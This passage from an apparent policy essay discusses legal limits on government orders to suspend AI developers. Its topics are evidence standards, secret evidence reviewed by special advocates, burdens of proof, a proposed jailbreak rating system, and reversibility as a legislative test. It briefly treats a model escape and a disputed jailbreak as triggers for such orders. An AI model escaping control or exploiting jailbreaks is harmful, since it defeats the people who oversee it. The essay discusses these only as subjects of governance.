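The refunds show that a government can reverse most of an enormous unlawful order when it has taken only money and kept good records. But even then, repayment took months, favoured companies with lawyers, and mostly missed people who had paid indirectly. An AI developer would find it much harder to recover from an unlawful suspension, because nobody keeps a record of the customers it would have won or the research it would have finished. A legislature therefore shouldn't classify a measure as reversible just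 because a court could later order a refund. If the legislature promises compensation, the agency should pay without waiting for a claim.

### Secret evidence and the burden of proof

A judge can enforce most of the illustrative clause without seeing secret evidence. Public records show whether 14 days have passed, and the developer will usually know if an agency took a copy of its model. But the evidence that the trigger was met may need to stay secret, because it may come from an intelligence source or describe a flaw that attackers could use.

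Outsiders can't resolve the conflicting accounts that Maldonado describes because the government never published its evidence for the June order. White House adviser David Sacks reportedly said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that produced a harmful result. A written record would have made it much easier to tell who was right.

Officials can write the evidence down without publishing it. A judge could read it in private, and the developer could get a summary. British courts go further in some national security cases by appointing a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who can challenge secret evidence on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to see it. The advocate generally can't discuss the evidence with that person after reading it. In 2009 the House of Lords held that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism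 suspects' movements, had to be told enough about the allegations to answer them.

That minimum matters even more for AI, because the developer's engineers may be the only people who can tell an escape from a routine backup. An official who hides the details from the developer is therefore more likely to make a mistake, and a special advocate who can't consult the engineers may not notice it.

The Director should have to prove that the event in paragraph 1 probably happened. Reasonable grounds for believing there is a danger should be enough for the first 14 days, since requiring proof of likely harm would rule out orders against unlikely catastrophes. To get an extension, the Director should also have to show that the fault probably remains. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the order should lapse.

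A developer could exploit this burden by hiding its logs, which would make the most secretive developers the hardest to stop. Perez wants supervising authorities and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to the evidence needed to justify a stop. A court could also presume that the event happened if the developer destroyed the records.

The clause wouldn't have authorized the June order on the facts made public, because a demonstrated jailbreak isn't one of its triggers. A legislature might reasonably want to add severe jailbreaks, but "severe" would be open to argument. Maldonado proposes a common system for rating and disclosing jailbreaks, modelled on the one security researchers use for software flaws. Officials could then act only above a stated rating. For this to work, whoever assigns the ratings would have to be independent of both the official and the developer.

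### A reason for the list, not the test for each order

Reversibility works better as a standard for legislators choosing which acts to permit than as a test officials apply to each order. Legislators can take months to hear from engineers, hospitals and small developers about what each measure would do before permitting or forbidding it. An official responding to a dangerous model that is already running has no time for that, and should have to answer only narrower questions, such as whether the order names a permitted act and whether anyone would gain a copy of the model.

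The statute should still state reversibility as its purpose, so that if a word on the list has two plausible meanings, a judge could choose the one that makes the action easier to undo. For instance, a power to "disconnect" a cluster would cover unplugging its cables but not destroying them.

The general standard could also fill gaps in the list if a judge applied it. An official who needed to block a shared software store, which is not a listed act, could ask a judge for permission to do so for a few days. The judge would agree only if engineers could restore the store afterwards and no less disruptive listed act would work. Getting permission might take several hours, during which the official could isolate the affected clusters. Destroying equipment would still need the two approvals required by the narrow exception for irreversible acts.

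Legislators would have to revise the list as AI systems changed, and each emergency would probably produce requests for new powers. If the agency could add them itself, the list would grow to include whatever officials had found useful. Each addition should therefore require a vote in the legislature, held after a judge's temporary permission for the measure has expired and engineers can report whether they managed to undo it.
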